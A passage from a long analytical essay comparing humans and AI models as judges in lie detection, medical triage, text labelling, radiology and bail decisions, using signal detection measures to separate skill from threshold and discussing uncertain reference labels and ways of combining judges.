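6. Repeat the test after changing the model, the tasks combined in the prompt or the earlier conversation left in it, since each of these can move the threshold even when the instructions stay the same.

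## Humans and machines judging the same kinds of case

Research on lie detection, medical triage and text labelling contradicts, in places, the claim people sometimes make that humans under-diagnose and machines over-diagnose. A fair test of this claim would give humans and machines the same cases and instructions, and check their answers against a standard that came from neither. Few studies do all of that, but the research in these three areas comes close enough to count as evidence.

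### Believing liars and accusing the honest

In lie detection the positive cases are lies, so a miss is a lie that the judge believes and a false alarm is an honest statement that the judge calls a lie. Researchers often report accuracy and "truth-bias", the share of all statements that the judge believes. If half the statements are lies, a reader can recover both error rates from these two numbers:

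recall = accuracy + 50% − truth-bias

false-alarm rate = 150% − accuracy − truth-bias

A truth-bias above 50% then means that the judge is conservative.

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that people were right 50–53% of the time and believed 59–64% of statements. At the midpoint of each range, and assuming that half the statements were lies, people caught about 40% of the lies and disbelieved about 37% of the honest statements. People therefore lean towards belief (c = +0.3), but their main problem is that they can hardly tell lies from truth (d' = 0.1).

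People's lean towards believing others may be sensible outside the laboratory. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty because lies are rare and come mostly from a few prolific liars. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) adds that people hesitate to accuse others because a false accusation has harmful social consequences. The rarity of lies and the harm done by false accusations are each a reason to require stronger evidence before judging a statement to be a lie.

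The language models that Markowitz and Hancock tested judged 67–99% of statements truthful, depending on the prompt, although models might be expected to accuse more freely than people because they don't risk damaging friendships. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) gives the combined error rates of those early models, which included GPT-3.5.

| What the prompt told the models | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
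|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how likely a lie was | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5 | +2.6 |
| The text might be deceptive | 5% | 1% | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Half the texts were deceptive | 45% | 22% | 0.6 | +0.5 |

Accuracy rose from 51% to 61% when the prompt stated the share of lies, but almost all of the gain came from a lower threshold rather than better lie detection.

### Newer models on the same reviews

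Barkett and colleagues then had eight newer models judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, using three similar prompts. They were testing whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are less likely than others to judge a review truthful. The table shows six of the models, with error rates calculated from the published accuracy and truth-bias. The values of c were calculated after adding the usual 0.5 to each count.

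| Model | Neutral prompt: recall / false-alarm rate | c | Prompt that mentions deception: recall / false-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% / 1% | +1.7 | 12% / 2% | +1.6 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 59% / 25% | +0.2 | 75% / 26% | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% / 8% | +0.9 | 43% / 26% | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 53% / 14% | +0.5 | 80% / 62% | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% / 36% | +0.3 | 47% / 46% | +0.1 |
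| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 10% / 5% | +1.4 | 42% / 20% | +0.5 |

With the neutral prompt, o3 was right on 67% of the reviews and GPT-4.1 on 54.5%, but both had a d' of about 0.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have ranked the reviews about as well as o3 but judged nearly all of them truthful. Mentioning deception in the prompt turned Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a conservative judge into a liberal one. It also made the model worse at the task, lowering its d' from about 1.1 to 0.6.

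On average, the reasoning models judged 59% of the reviews truthful and the others 71%. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces truth-bias, though not to human levels. Their figures don't fit that conclusion well. R1, a reasoning model, judged more reviews truthful than V3, which does not reason. Averaged over the three prompts, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and V3 each judged fewer than 56% of the reviews truthful, below the human range of 59–64%. No people judged these 200 reviews, so the human range comes from Markowitz and Hancock's experiments.

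### One model that leaned both ways

The same model can judge most people truthful or most people liars, depending on the material. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with a single model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of them truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it classified more than three quarters of them as liars. A Michigan State University article, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), gives the accuracy in one of the studies as 85.8% on lies and 19.5% on truths.

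| Material | Recall | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about friends (if half were lies) | 36% | 21% | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| An interrogation | 86% | 80% | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The model did poorly on both tasks, and its threshold moved by about 1.6 standard deviations between them. It seems to have responded to the setting, treating a person under questioning as probably guilty, rather than to differences between liars and honest people.

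How much a lean toward accusing lowers accuracy depends on the share of lies. At the interrogation's error rates, accuracy would be 53% if half the people were lying but only 26% if a tenth were. Markowitz and Levine report an even lower accuracy for the model, 15.9%, on interviews with a realistic share of lies. People get more than 70% right on those interviews, so the model was both far less skilled than they were and readier to accuse.

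Classifiers trained to detect deception do better on sets with equal numbers of lies and truths, but they also handle unequal sets badly. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 25 years of research and estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% on equal sets. When either lies or truths make up 90% of the statements, the estimate is 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% achieved by always giving the more common answer.

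The text a model reads just before judging can also move its threshold. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements from five collections, including trial testimony, hotel reviews and interviews about cheating. Before each judgement, a search program looked up passages from papers on one of seven theories of deception and added them to the prompt. The models also judged every statement without them. Accuracy was about the same either way, at 54.5% and 54.6%.

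The choice of theory hardly affected accuracy but greatly changed how often the models believed a statement. They believed 32.2% of statements when given passages on the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check, and 88.1% when given passages on truth-default theory. Without any passages they believed 59.7%, which is within the human range. If half the statements were lies and accuracy was 54.5% with either theory, the models given the verifiability approach caught 72% of lies and disbelieved 63% of truths, while those given truth-default theory caught 16% of lies and disbelieved 7% of truths. Levine devised truth-default theory but took no part in building the search systems or analysing the results.

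*Misinformation Detection by AI Chatbots and Humans* directly compared 15 chatbots with 2,461 people on a related task, judging whether claims about politics and vaccines are true. The clear difference was that the chatbots were much better at telling true claims from false ones. They varied widely in how readily they accepted a claim, and many leaned towards acceptance or rejection as strongly as people did.

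### Triage errors towards the middle

Medical triage rates how urgently a patient needs care on a scale, not as a yes or no. In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported testing ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, on 60 short case descriptions, which produced 960 responses. The chatbot under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were, and over-triaged about 65% of the non-urgent cases.

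Neither "too conservative" nor "too liberal" describes the chatbot, although its result for emergencies alone would suggest the first and its result for non-urgent cases alone would suggest the second. Every error at the ends of a scale has to go towards the middle, because a judge cannot over-triage an emergency or under-triage a case that needs no care. A judge who picked one of four levels at random would under-triage 75% of emergencies and over-triage 75% of cases that need no care.

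Noise alone can't explain the chatbot's results, though, at least in the bell-curve model. Suppose there are three levels of urgency, with evidence centred at 0, 2 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A neutral judge would put the boundaries halfway between them, at 1 and 3, and would get 16% of the cases at each end wrong. This judge's error rate at the ends could never exceed 50%, however poor the evidence. Error rates of 65% and 52% require boundaries further out, at about −0.4 and 4.05.

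| Question the judge answers | Recall | False-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an emergency, or a middling case? | 48% | 2% | +1.0 |
| Is this a middling case, or a non-urgent one? | 99% | 65% | −1.4 |

A scale with three levels has two thresholds. This judge is conservative about calling a case an emergency and liberal about sending people to a doctor. It gets 97% of the middling cases right because it puts nearly every case in the middle category. Lowering both thresholds would catch more emergencies but send even more healthy people to a doctor. The remedy is to move the thresholds closer together, so that the judge gives both extreme answers more readily.

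A judge might favour the middle category to avoid being badly wrong. If, on the evidence, a patient is equally likely to have an emergency or a trivial complaint, advising them to see a doctor tomorrow is certain to be wrong, but only by one step. That policy would be reasonable if the harm grew steadily with the size of the error. In medicine, however, advice that is one step too low can kill a patient with an emergency, while advice that is one step too high usually leads only to an unnecessary appointment.

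When few patients have emergencies, the total number of errors can hide the more dangerous kind. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have an emergency and 500 have nothing urgent. At the measured rates, the chatbot would under-triage about 10 people and over-triage about 325, so a count of errors would make it look over-cautious. The rates come from only 60 cases, although the chatbot answered each about 16 times. They also don't show how doctors or nurses would have judged the same descriptions, so we can't tell from them whether the chatbot under-triages more than people do.

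### Labels that people left out

The best support for the claim comes from text labelling. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) studied short sentences from the language-learning company Duolingo. Language experts had labelled what each sentence reveals about its speaker, such as being a parent, a child or a vegetarian. The researchers had some of the sentences labelled again under more detailed rules. Measured against the new labels, the original ones had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but a recall often near 0.5. At a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, annotators apply a label only about 56 times for every 100 sentences that deserve it. A language model had found some of the missing labels, including one for the Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

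The annotators' true recall was probably higher, because the researchers chose about two sentences on which the model and the original annotators disagreed for every one on which they agreed. Suppose annotators label 900 of 1,000 vegetarian sentences and a model finds the other 100. A sample of all 100 omissions and 100 of the agreed sentences would put the annotators' recall at 50% instead of the true 90%. The definition of an adult speaker had also changed to cover professional and financial responsibilities, so some "omissions" may have been correct under the old definition.

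The high precision is also doubtful for the two gender labels. Gao and colleagues explain that the dispute over these labels was mainly about whether to infer a speaker's gender from a partner's. The new rules forbid this, so some of the original labels would be false alarms. For labels this rare, 90% precision and 80% recall imply a kappa of about 0.84 between the old and new labels, but the reported values are 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female".

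Gao and colleagues also scored the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against the original labels. Its precision was about 95% on "male", "female" and "child", but its recall was 56%, 46% and 30% respectively, so by this standard it was the model that missed labels.

### Errors that only the machines saw

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) seems to show the other half of the claim. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked English translations of Pali Buddhist texts for mistakes, and their majority verdict counted. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, judged 500 of the same translations.

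| | Panel finds an error | Panel finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger finds an error | 185 | 5 | 190 |
| Metzger finds none | 102 | 208 | 310 |

The panel had a recall of 97.4%, a precision of 64.5% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, which gives a d' of 2.4 and a c of −0.7. Metzger calls this "conservative overcalling", meaning that the panel erred on the side of caution, but in signal detection terms it is liberal.

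But the panel's verdicts helped decide which translations were in the set. For example, Metzger included 100 because the panel had found an error in them even though they were rated low-risk on another measure. The panel flagged 57% of the 500 translations, compared with an estimated 12% of the whole collection of 46,479. Its false-alarm rate in the whole collection therefore can't be much above 12%, let alone 33%.

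Metzger confirmed an error in 95% of the translations where the panel saw a major one, in 44% of those where it saw a minor one, and in 2% of those it passed. If these shares held for the whole collection, a rough correction would give the panel a recall of about 77% and a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Its c would be about +0.4, making it a conservative judge. It would still flag about 40% more translations than contain errors, because most translations are sound. The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on the five errors that the panel missed.

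Both Gao and Metzger studied cases that a model flagged and a person did not. Such a case counts as a human miss if later labels agree with the model, but as a machine false alarm if the person's label is the standard. Someone who combined both kinds of study could conclude that people under-diagnose and machines over-diagnose, even though every study had observed only that the model flagged more cases.

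### Over-flagging confined to one topic

Even when a model clearly flags more than people do, the cause may be how the question was asked rather than the model's threshold. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had models and crowd workers label German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of about 26,000 comments on immigration when asked for a single overall verdict. It flagged 21.8% when asked the two questions the workers had answered, whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively.

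Hakimi and colleagues point out that this is close to the workers' own rate of 21.7%, but the workers labelled a sample that the researchers had enriched with comments GPT-5.2 had flagged. The workers confirmed about half of the flags from the single-question version. Adjusting for the enrichment suggests that the workers would have flagged roughly 17% of the full collection, so the model was probably still over-flagging by about a quarter.

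The two questions helped greatly on some topics but hardly at all on border control. For comments about welfare and economic competition, the gap between GPT-5.2's flag rate and the workers' fell from 29 percentage points to 1. For comments about border control, it stayed above 45 points. Another model, Qwen3.5, over-flagged the border control comments by 55 points, or 63 when it did not reason first. The models seem to have treated negative talk about borders as hostility to immigrants, whatever the writer's position. A low threshold for flagging would have produced extra flags on every topic.

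Hakimi and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each set of labels and compared their verdicts with the workers' majority verdicts. Classifiers trained on human labels raised 2.1 false alarms for every miss. Those trained on GPT-5.2's answers to the two questions raised about as many, and those trained on Qwen3.5's raised 3.2. The researchers had given extra weight to the rarer class in training, which lowers a classifier's threshold for flagging a case regardless of who supplied the labels. Someone who saw only the finished classifiers might attribute their tendency toward false alarms to the machines rather than to the developers' weighting.

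People can over-flag too. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked crowd workers and models to mark factual errors in short hotel descriptions. Experts who checked 60 of the workers' marks found no error in 32 of them. The workers seem to have marked information as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find it in the longer source text. GPT-4o marked far more errors than the workers, while o3-mini marked very few, and those few were accurate. Telling the models to be more lenient, with an example of a correct description, increased the number of errors they marked.

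### Where the claim holds

The claim holds for Gemini 1.5 Flash in interrogations, if people tend to judge statements truthful there as they do elsewhere, and for comments about border control. It also holds for Duolingo's labels, if the revised labels are right. It reverses for most models judging hotel reviews with a neutral prompt, since GPT-4.1 and R1 judged far more reviews truthful than people usually do. It also reverses for hotel descriptions, where crowd workers marked errors that weren't there and o3-mini marked hardly any. In the personality disorder study described earlier, it holds for borderline disorder but not for narcissism. In triage, the chatbot's errors don't fit either half of the claim.

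Machines also differ from one another more than the average machine differs from people. On the same reviews with the same neutral prompt, c ranged from +0.2 to +1.7 across models, with the human value of about +0.3 near the low end. Changing the material or the prompt moved a single model's c by more than one standard deviation. A general rule about machines would therefore predict a new model's errors poorly, even if it were true on average. Most of the models in these studies are at least a year old, and the results give no reason to expect their successors to lean the same way.

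The studies can't separate a judge's bias from the bias of whoever supplied the correct answers. Loconte and colleagues found that only 12% of 289 reports on automated lie detection used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify. In 26%, the researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from other people's impressions. If those people tend to believe liars, a machine that correctly flags a lie will appear to raise a false alarm.

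These comparisons also cannot separate the effect of being human from the effect of the pressures people face. A person who accuses a friend of lying may lose the friend, and an annotator who reads thousands of sentences gets tired, while a model has neither problem. To find out whether such pressures cause people's misses, researchers would have to vary the consequences of a false accusation, or the length of a shift, while people and models judged the same cases.

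## When the correct answer is itself uncertain

Every error rate is measured by comparing a judge's answers with reference labels, which are answers assumed to be correct. People usually supply these labels, and they sometimes get them wrong. Sometimes nobody can supply them, because acting on a verdict prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right.

### When the reference misses real cases

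Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. The doctors who labelled the scans found 60 of the tumours and raised no false alarms. A machine flags 90 of the 100 tumours and nothing else. If it is as likely to find a tumour the doctors missed as one they found, it flags 54 of the 60 labelled tumours and 36 of the 40 unlabelled ones.

| | Compared with the truth | Compared with the doctors' labels |
|---|---|---|
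| Hits | 90 | 54 |
| Misses | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms | 0 | 36 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 100% | 60% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Cases flagged per 100 positives | 90 | 150 |

The machine flags 10% too few scans but appears to flag 50% too many. Its measured precision is its true precision multiplied by the doctors' recall, provided the labels contain no false alarms and the machine and the doctors miss cases independently. If the labels do contain false alarms, a machine that correctly leaves those scans unflagged appears to miss cases.

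If a machine had learned the doctors' mistakes, like the blood-cell networks described earlier, and flagged exactly the 60 tumours they found, its measured precision and recall would both be 100%, even though it missed the other 40 tumours.

The usual remedy is to have experts re-examine the 36 disputed scans. If they confirm all 36 tumours, the machine's measured recall becomes 90 out of 96, or 94%. That is still slightly too high, because four scans with tumours that both the doctors and the machine missed are still labelled healthy. Researchers can estimate the number of such scans from how many tumours both found. The doctors found 54 of the machine's 90 tumours, or 60%. If the two miss cases independently, the doctors should also have found 60% of all tumours, and since they found 60, the total should be 100. In practice, doctors and machines probably tend to miss the same faint tumours,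 which would make the estimate too low.

Some false-alarm rates are too high to be explained by real cases that the reference missed. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a commercial AI system on about 201,000 German mammograms, using as its reference the verdict of two doctors, with a third opinion where they disagreed. The system's accuracy was 56% and its F1 was 0.15, which implies that it flagged roughly 45% of the mammograms the doctors considered normal, or more than 80,000. Cancer is so rare in screening that tumours the doctors overlooked could account for only a small fraction of these false alarms.

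The human score in that comparison, an F1 of 0.75, means little. Elangovan and colleagues had no reading from an independent doctor, so they used a label picked at random from those that made up the reference. On the 92% of scans where both doctors agreed, that label was bound to match the reference, giving a perfect human score.

### When experts disagree

Even a carefully chosen reference answer is doubtful where experts disagree. If each expert has a 60% chance of giving the majority's answer, a new expert of equal skill will score about 60% against that answer, while coin tosses will score about 50%. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that the new expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 such cases. If each expert has a 90% chance of agreeing with the majority, a score of at least 80% is almost certain.

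Disagreement can also look like over-diagnosis. If the majority labels 1% of cases positive, an expert who agrees with it on 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives has a precision of only 8%. This is the same effect as in the 1914 test for a rare disease, but here the expert's "errors" may only be differences of opinion.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. They tried this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford that five radiologists had labelled independently, using the majority's answer as the reference. The table compares three other radiologists with Google's Gemini 3 at spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The false-alarm rates and d' are approximate, calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

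| Agreement among the five | X-rays | Radiologists: recall / false-alarm rate | d' | Gemini 3: recall / false-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 74% / 43% | 0.8 | 100% / 90% | 0.9 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 92% / 15% | 2.4 | 96% / 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 97% / 1% | 4.2 | 96% / 49% | 1.8 |

On the X-rays that split the five radiologists, the test could not distinguish the human experts from Gemini, a much weaker judge. Gemini had an F1 of 0.75 and the experts 0.72, but a program that flagged all 50 X-rays would have scored 0.73. Where the five agreed, the experts were obviously more skilled. Gemini was liberal at every level of agreement, so in this case its readiness to flag was visible even where disagreement hid its lack of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had nearly identical results on this task.

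The method has a weakness when the groups have different base rates, because a lower base rate alone reduces F1. For enlarged hearts, Gemini's overall F1 was 0.66 and the radiologists' was 0.68, but on the X-rays where all five agreed, the scores were 0.35 and 0.70. Elangovan and colleagues take this as a sign that the overall similarity was misleading. But only 6 of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, compared with half of the ones where the five were split. The gap in accuracy grew much less, from 3 percentage points to 7. Gemini did raise more false alarms on the unanimous X-rays, about 8% against the radiologists' 1%, so the difference is real but smaller than it appears from F1. Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate for each group would avoid this problem.

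Agreement among five people is also only a rough measure of certainty. If each radiologist has an 80% chance of seeing something, all five will see it about a third of the time, so some doubtful cases will get unanimous agreement. Unanimous radiologists can also all be wrong, and then the reference fails as it did in the tumour example.

### When outcomes are known only for some cases

At a bail hearing, a judge predicts whether a defendant would commit a crime if released. Defendants who would are the positive cases, and jailing a defendant counts as flagging. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the miss is visible. But if the judge jails someone, nobody learns what that person would have done, so nobody can tell a hit from a false alarm. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Someone who counted only the known errors would find only misses and might conclude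 that the judge was too lenient, even if the judge had jailed many people who would not have committed a crime.

Doctors usually biopsy only patients with suspicious scans, so they discover false alarms but don't learn of missed cancers unless they become apparent later.

One way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But judges see information that the records leave out. If they use it to jail the more dangerous of two defendants with identical records, the assumption understates the risk that jailed defendants pose. It therefore overstates the judges' false alarms and makes an algorithm that would release those defendants look better than it is.

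Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, instead used differences in leniency between judges who received cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. An algorithm can start with those 90 and jail the 10 it rates as riskiest. The remaining 80 were all in fact released, so their outcomes are known, and researchers can compare their crime rate with that of the 80 whom the strict judges released.

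Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In both cases, the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the estimates depend on assumptions about what those people would have done if released.

### A randomised trial of advice to judges

Kosuke Imai and colleagues approached the problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. They studied the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that scores a defendant's age and criminal history and recommends either cash bail or release without payment. A computer calculated the recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. Here cash bail counts as flagging, although some defendants pay it and go free. These are the interim counts for new crimes, from slides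 for a talk by Imai (2025), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime (correct rejection) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Released, new crime (miss) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail (hit or false alarm) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The counts give only a range for the judge's error rates. If everyone given cash bail would have committed a crime when released without it, the judge's recall without advice was 53%. If none would have, recall was zero and the false-alarm rate was 33%.

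The effect of the advice is easier to measure. Because the cases were divided at random, both groups should contain about the same share of harmless people. The judge either releases a harmless person (a correct rejection) or imposes unnecessary bail (a false alarm), so a rise of 0.7 percentage points in correct rejections means an equal fall in false alarms. Misses fell by 1.1 points. In the published paper, also called *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report that neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error is roughly 4 points for each, so the trial could have failed to detect a modest benefit or harm.

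The judge did respond to the advice, disagreeing with the formula in 24% of cases, down from 30%, but the share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) likewise concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The formula alone never decided a defendant's bail, but the trial gives some evidence of how it would have done. Among the 943 cases without advice, the formula recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and their outcomes are known. It also recommended releasing 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail, whose outcomes are unknown. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, the formula would raise more false alarms than the judge as long as more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble.

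Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this reasoning on both halves of the trial. They found that the formula would raise significantly more false alarms than the judge, with no clear difference in misses. The judge is the better choice if a false alarm is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. For new violent crimes, which are much rarer, their 2024 preprint gave a ratio of only 0.35.

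They also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. It too raised more false alarms than the judge, with no clear difference in misses. But the judge may have had more information, including a police affidavit and arguments from a defence lawyer, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would do with the same information.

These results seem to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, but the two studies used different algorithms and made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that jailed the same number of people, which tests discrimination. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%, so that comparison mixes discrimination with the choice of threshold. A higher threshold might have removed much of the formula's excess of false alarms while adding misses.

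It can also be unclear what counts as a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if bail would not prevent the crime. Of the 238 people given cash bail without advice, 53 committed a new crime anyway.

### Finding a disease that would never have caused harm

Error rates cannot measure overdiagnosis in the narrower medical sense, which is finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* describes how this can happen in cancer screening: a tumour may never progress, or it may grow so slowly that the woman dies of something else before she notices it.

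Finding a harmless cancer counts as a hit rather than a false alarm, because the cancer is real and a pathologist confirms it. It therefore raises both precision and recall. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and 15 of the cancers are harmless. One AI system finds 80 of the 85 dangerous cancers and 5 of the harmless ones. Another finds 75 of the dangerous cancers and all 15 harmless ones. If both raise the same number of false alarms, the second system has higher recall, 90% against 85%, and higher precision. Yet it misses twice as many dangerous cancers and exposes three times as many women to unnecessary treatment.

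Testing the systems only on dangerous cancers would solve this, but pathologists can't always tell which cancers are dangerous. Researchers can't wait to find out either, because doctors normally treat the cancers they find, which is another form of the selective labels problem. Researchers can estimate how many women are overdiagnosed, but they can't identify which women.

The most direct estimates of overdiagnosis come from randomised trials. Screening finds cancers early, so at first the screened group has more diagnoses even if none is unnecessary. If the trial doesn't offer screening to the control group afterwards, that group should catch up as its cancers cause symptoms. Any excess that remains years later is overdiagnosis. *Change in effectiveness of mammography screening with decreasing breast cancer mortality* cites a British panel's estimate of about 20%, based on trials in Malmö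 and Canada.

The estimated percentage of overdiagnosis depends on what researchers divide the excess cancers by. Suppose a screened group has 120 cancers, 80 of them found by screening, and an equally large control group has 110. The 10 excess cancers are 8% of all cancers in the screened group but 12.5% of those found by screening. *Overdiagnosis Due to Screening Mammography for Breast Cancer among Women* lists this choice, the length of follow-up and differences between populations among the reasons published estimates vary.

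Without a trial, researchers can compare places or periods with and without screening. For many years, Denmark offered organised screening to only a fifth of its population. Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark*, compared areas with and without screening and estimated 35% overdiagnosis before adjusting for other differences. A Norwegian study, *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening*, assumed that without overdiagnosis, breast cancer would have stayed as common as it was in 1980–1985. Under that assumption, a rise in cancer for any other reason could be counted as overdiagnosis.

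Ryser, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*, note that such comparisons usually give much higher estimates than statistical models of how cancers develop. They built such a model from the records of 35,986 American women, 718 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer. The model estimates when cancers begin, how long they stay silent, how many never progress and how often screening detects them. They chose the values that best explained which cancers were found at screenings and which appeared between them, then used death rates to calculate how many women would die of something else before their cancer caused symptoms.

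By one estimate, 15.4% of cancers found by screening women every two years from age 50 to 74 were overdiagnosed, with a plausible range of 9.4% to 26.5%. Cancers that would never progress made up 6.1 percentage points of this, a very uncertain figure with a range of 0.2 to 20.1. The other 9.3 points were cancers in women who would have died of something else first. The estimated share of overdiagnosed cancers rose from 11.5% at the first screening to 23.6% at the last, because older women are more likely to die of other causes.

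Overdiagnosis also affects the choice of threshold, because missing a harmless cancer is better than finding it. Suppose unnecessary treatment does half as much harm as timely treatment of a dangerous cancer does good. The estimates for ages 50 and 74 then imply that missing a cancer does about a fifth less harm on average at 74. If nothing else differs, doctors should therefore require somewhat stronger evidence before recalling an older woman.

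Estimates of the balance between benefit and harm also differ. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimates 1.25 overdiagnosed women for each breast cancer death that screening prevents. It also cites a European working group's 2012 figures, which imply about 0.5 overdiagnosed women per death prevented. Someone using the second estimate to choose a threshold would accept more false alarms to find another cancer than someone using the first, even if both saw the same recall and false-alarm rate.

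## Combining judges who err in opposite directions

Judge A misses many positive cases and Judge B raises many false alarms, so combining them seems an obvious remedy. The simplest rules are to flag a case if either judge flags it, or to flag it only if both do. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls these "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

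If the judges' errors are independent, the "either" rule misses a positive case only when both judges miss it:

recall = 1 − (1 − 0.691) × (1 − 0.933) = 0.979

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − 0.067) × (1 − 0.309) = 0.355

The "both" rule raises a false alarm only when both judges do:

recall = 0.691 × 0.933 = 0.645

false-alarm rate = 0.067 × 0.309 = 0.021

| | Misses per 100 positives | False alarms per 100 negatives | d' | c |
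|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A alone | 31 | 7 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Judge B alone | 7 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Either flags | 2 | 35 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Both flag | 35 | 2 | 2.4 | +0.8 |
| Average of their evidence | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 0 |

The opposite leanings don't cancel out under either rule. The "either" rule is more liberal than B, and the "both" rule is more conservative than A. Discrimination improves because two independent opinions contain more information than one. But when half the cases are positive, each rule is right 81% of the time, the same as A or B alone.

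The reason is that these judges' disagreements are uninformative. B flags and A passes 29% of positives and 29% of negatives, so such a case is no more likely to be positive than any other. Whether to flag it depends only on the base rate and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. At a base rate of 5%, "both" makes 37 errors per 1,000 cases and "either" makes 338, but "either" is still the better rule if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) likewise finds that "both" can help when positives are rare and "either" when they are common.

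Averaging works better because it uses the strength of each judge's evidence. If A barely passes a case that B finds very suspicious, the average will probably be high enough to flag it, whereas a yes-or-no answer hides how close A came to flagging it. Averaging requires scores on a common scale and a new threshold for the average. The blood-cell experiments described earlier showed that an average can miss many positives without a new threshold.

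### Why the judges need different information

Suppose A and B base their answers on identical evidence and differ only in their thresholds. B then flags everything that A flags, so "either" gives B's answers, "both" gives A's, and the pair has learned nothing. Real pairs usually fall between this extreme and independence. If ρ is the correlation between the two judges' evidence among cases of the same kind, averaging gives

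combined d' = d' × √[2 / (1 + ρ)]

| Correlation of the evidence | d' with "either" or "both" | d' with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. In that model, a decision maker can safely use less of the AI's information when errors are positively correlated, but the information still has some value.

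Two models may make more similar errors than a person and a model do. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models recognised synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The models tended to judge the same images correctly, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. This suggests that a model would be better paired with a person than with another model.

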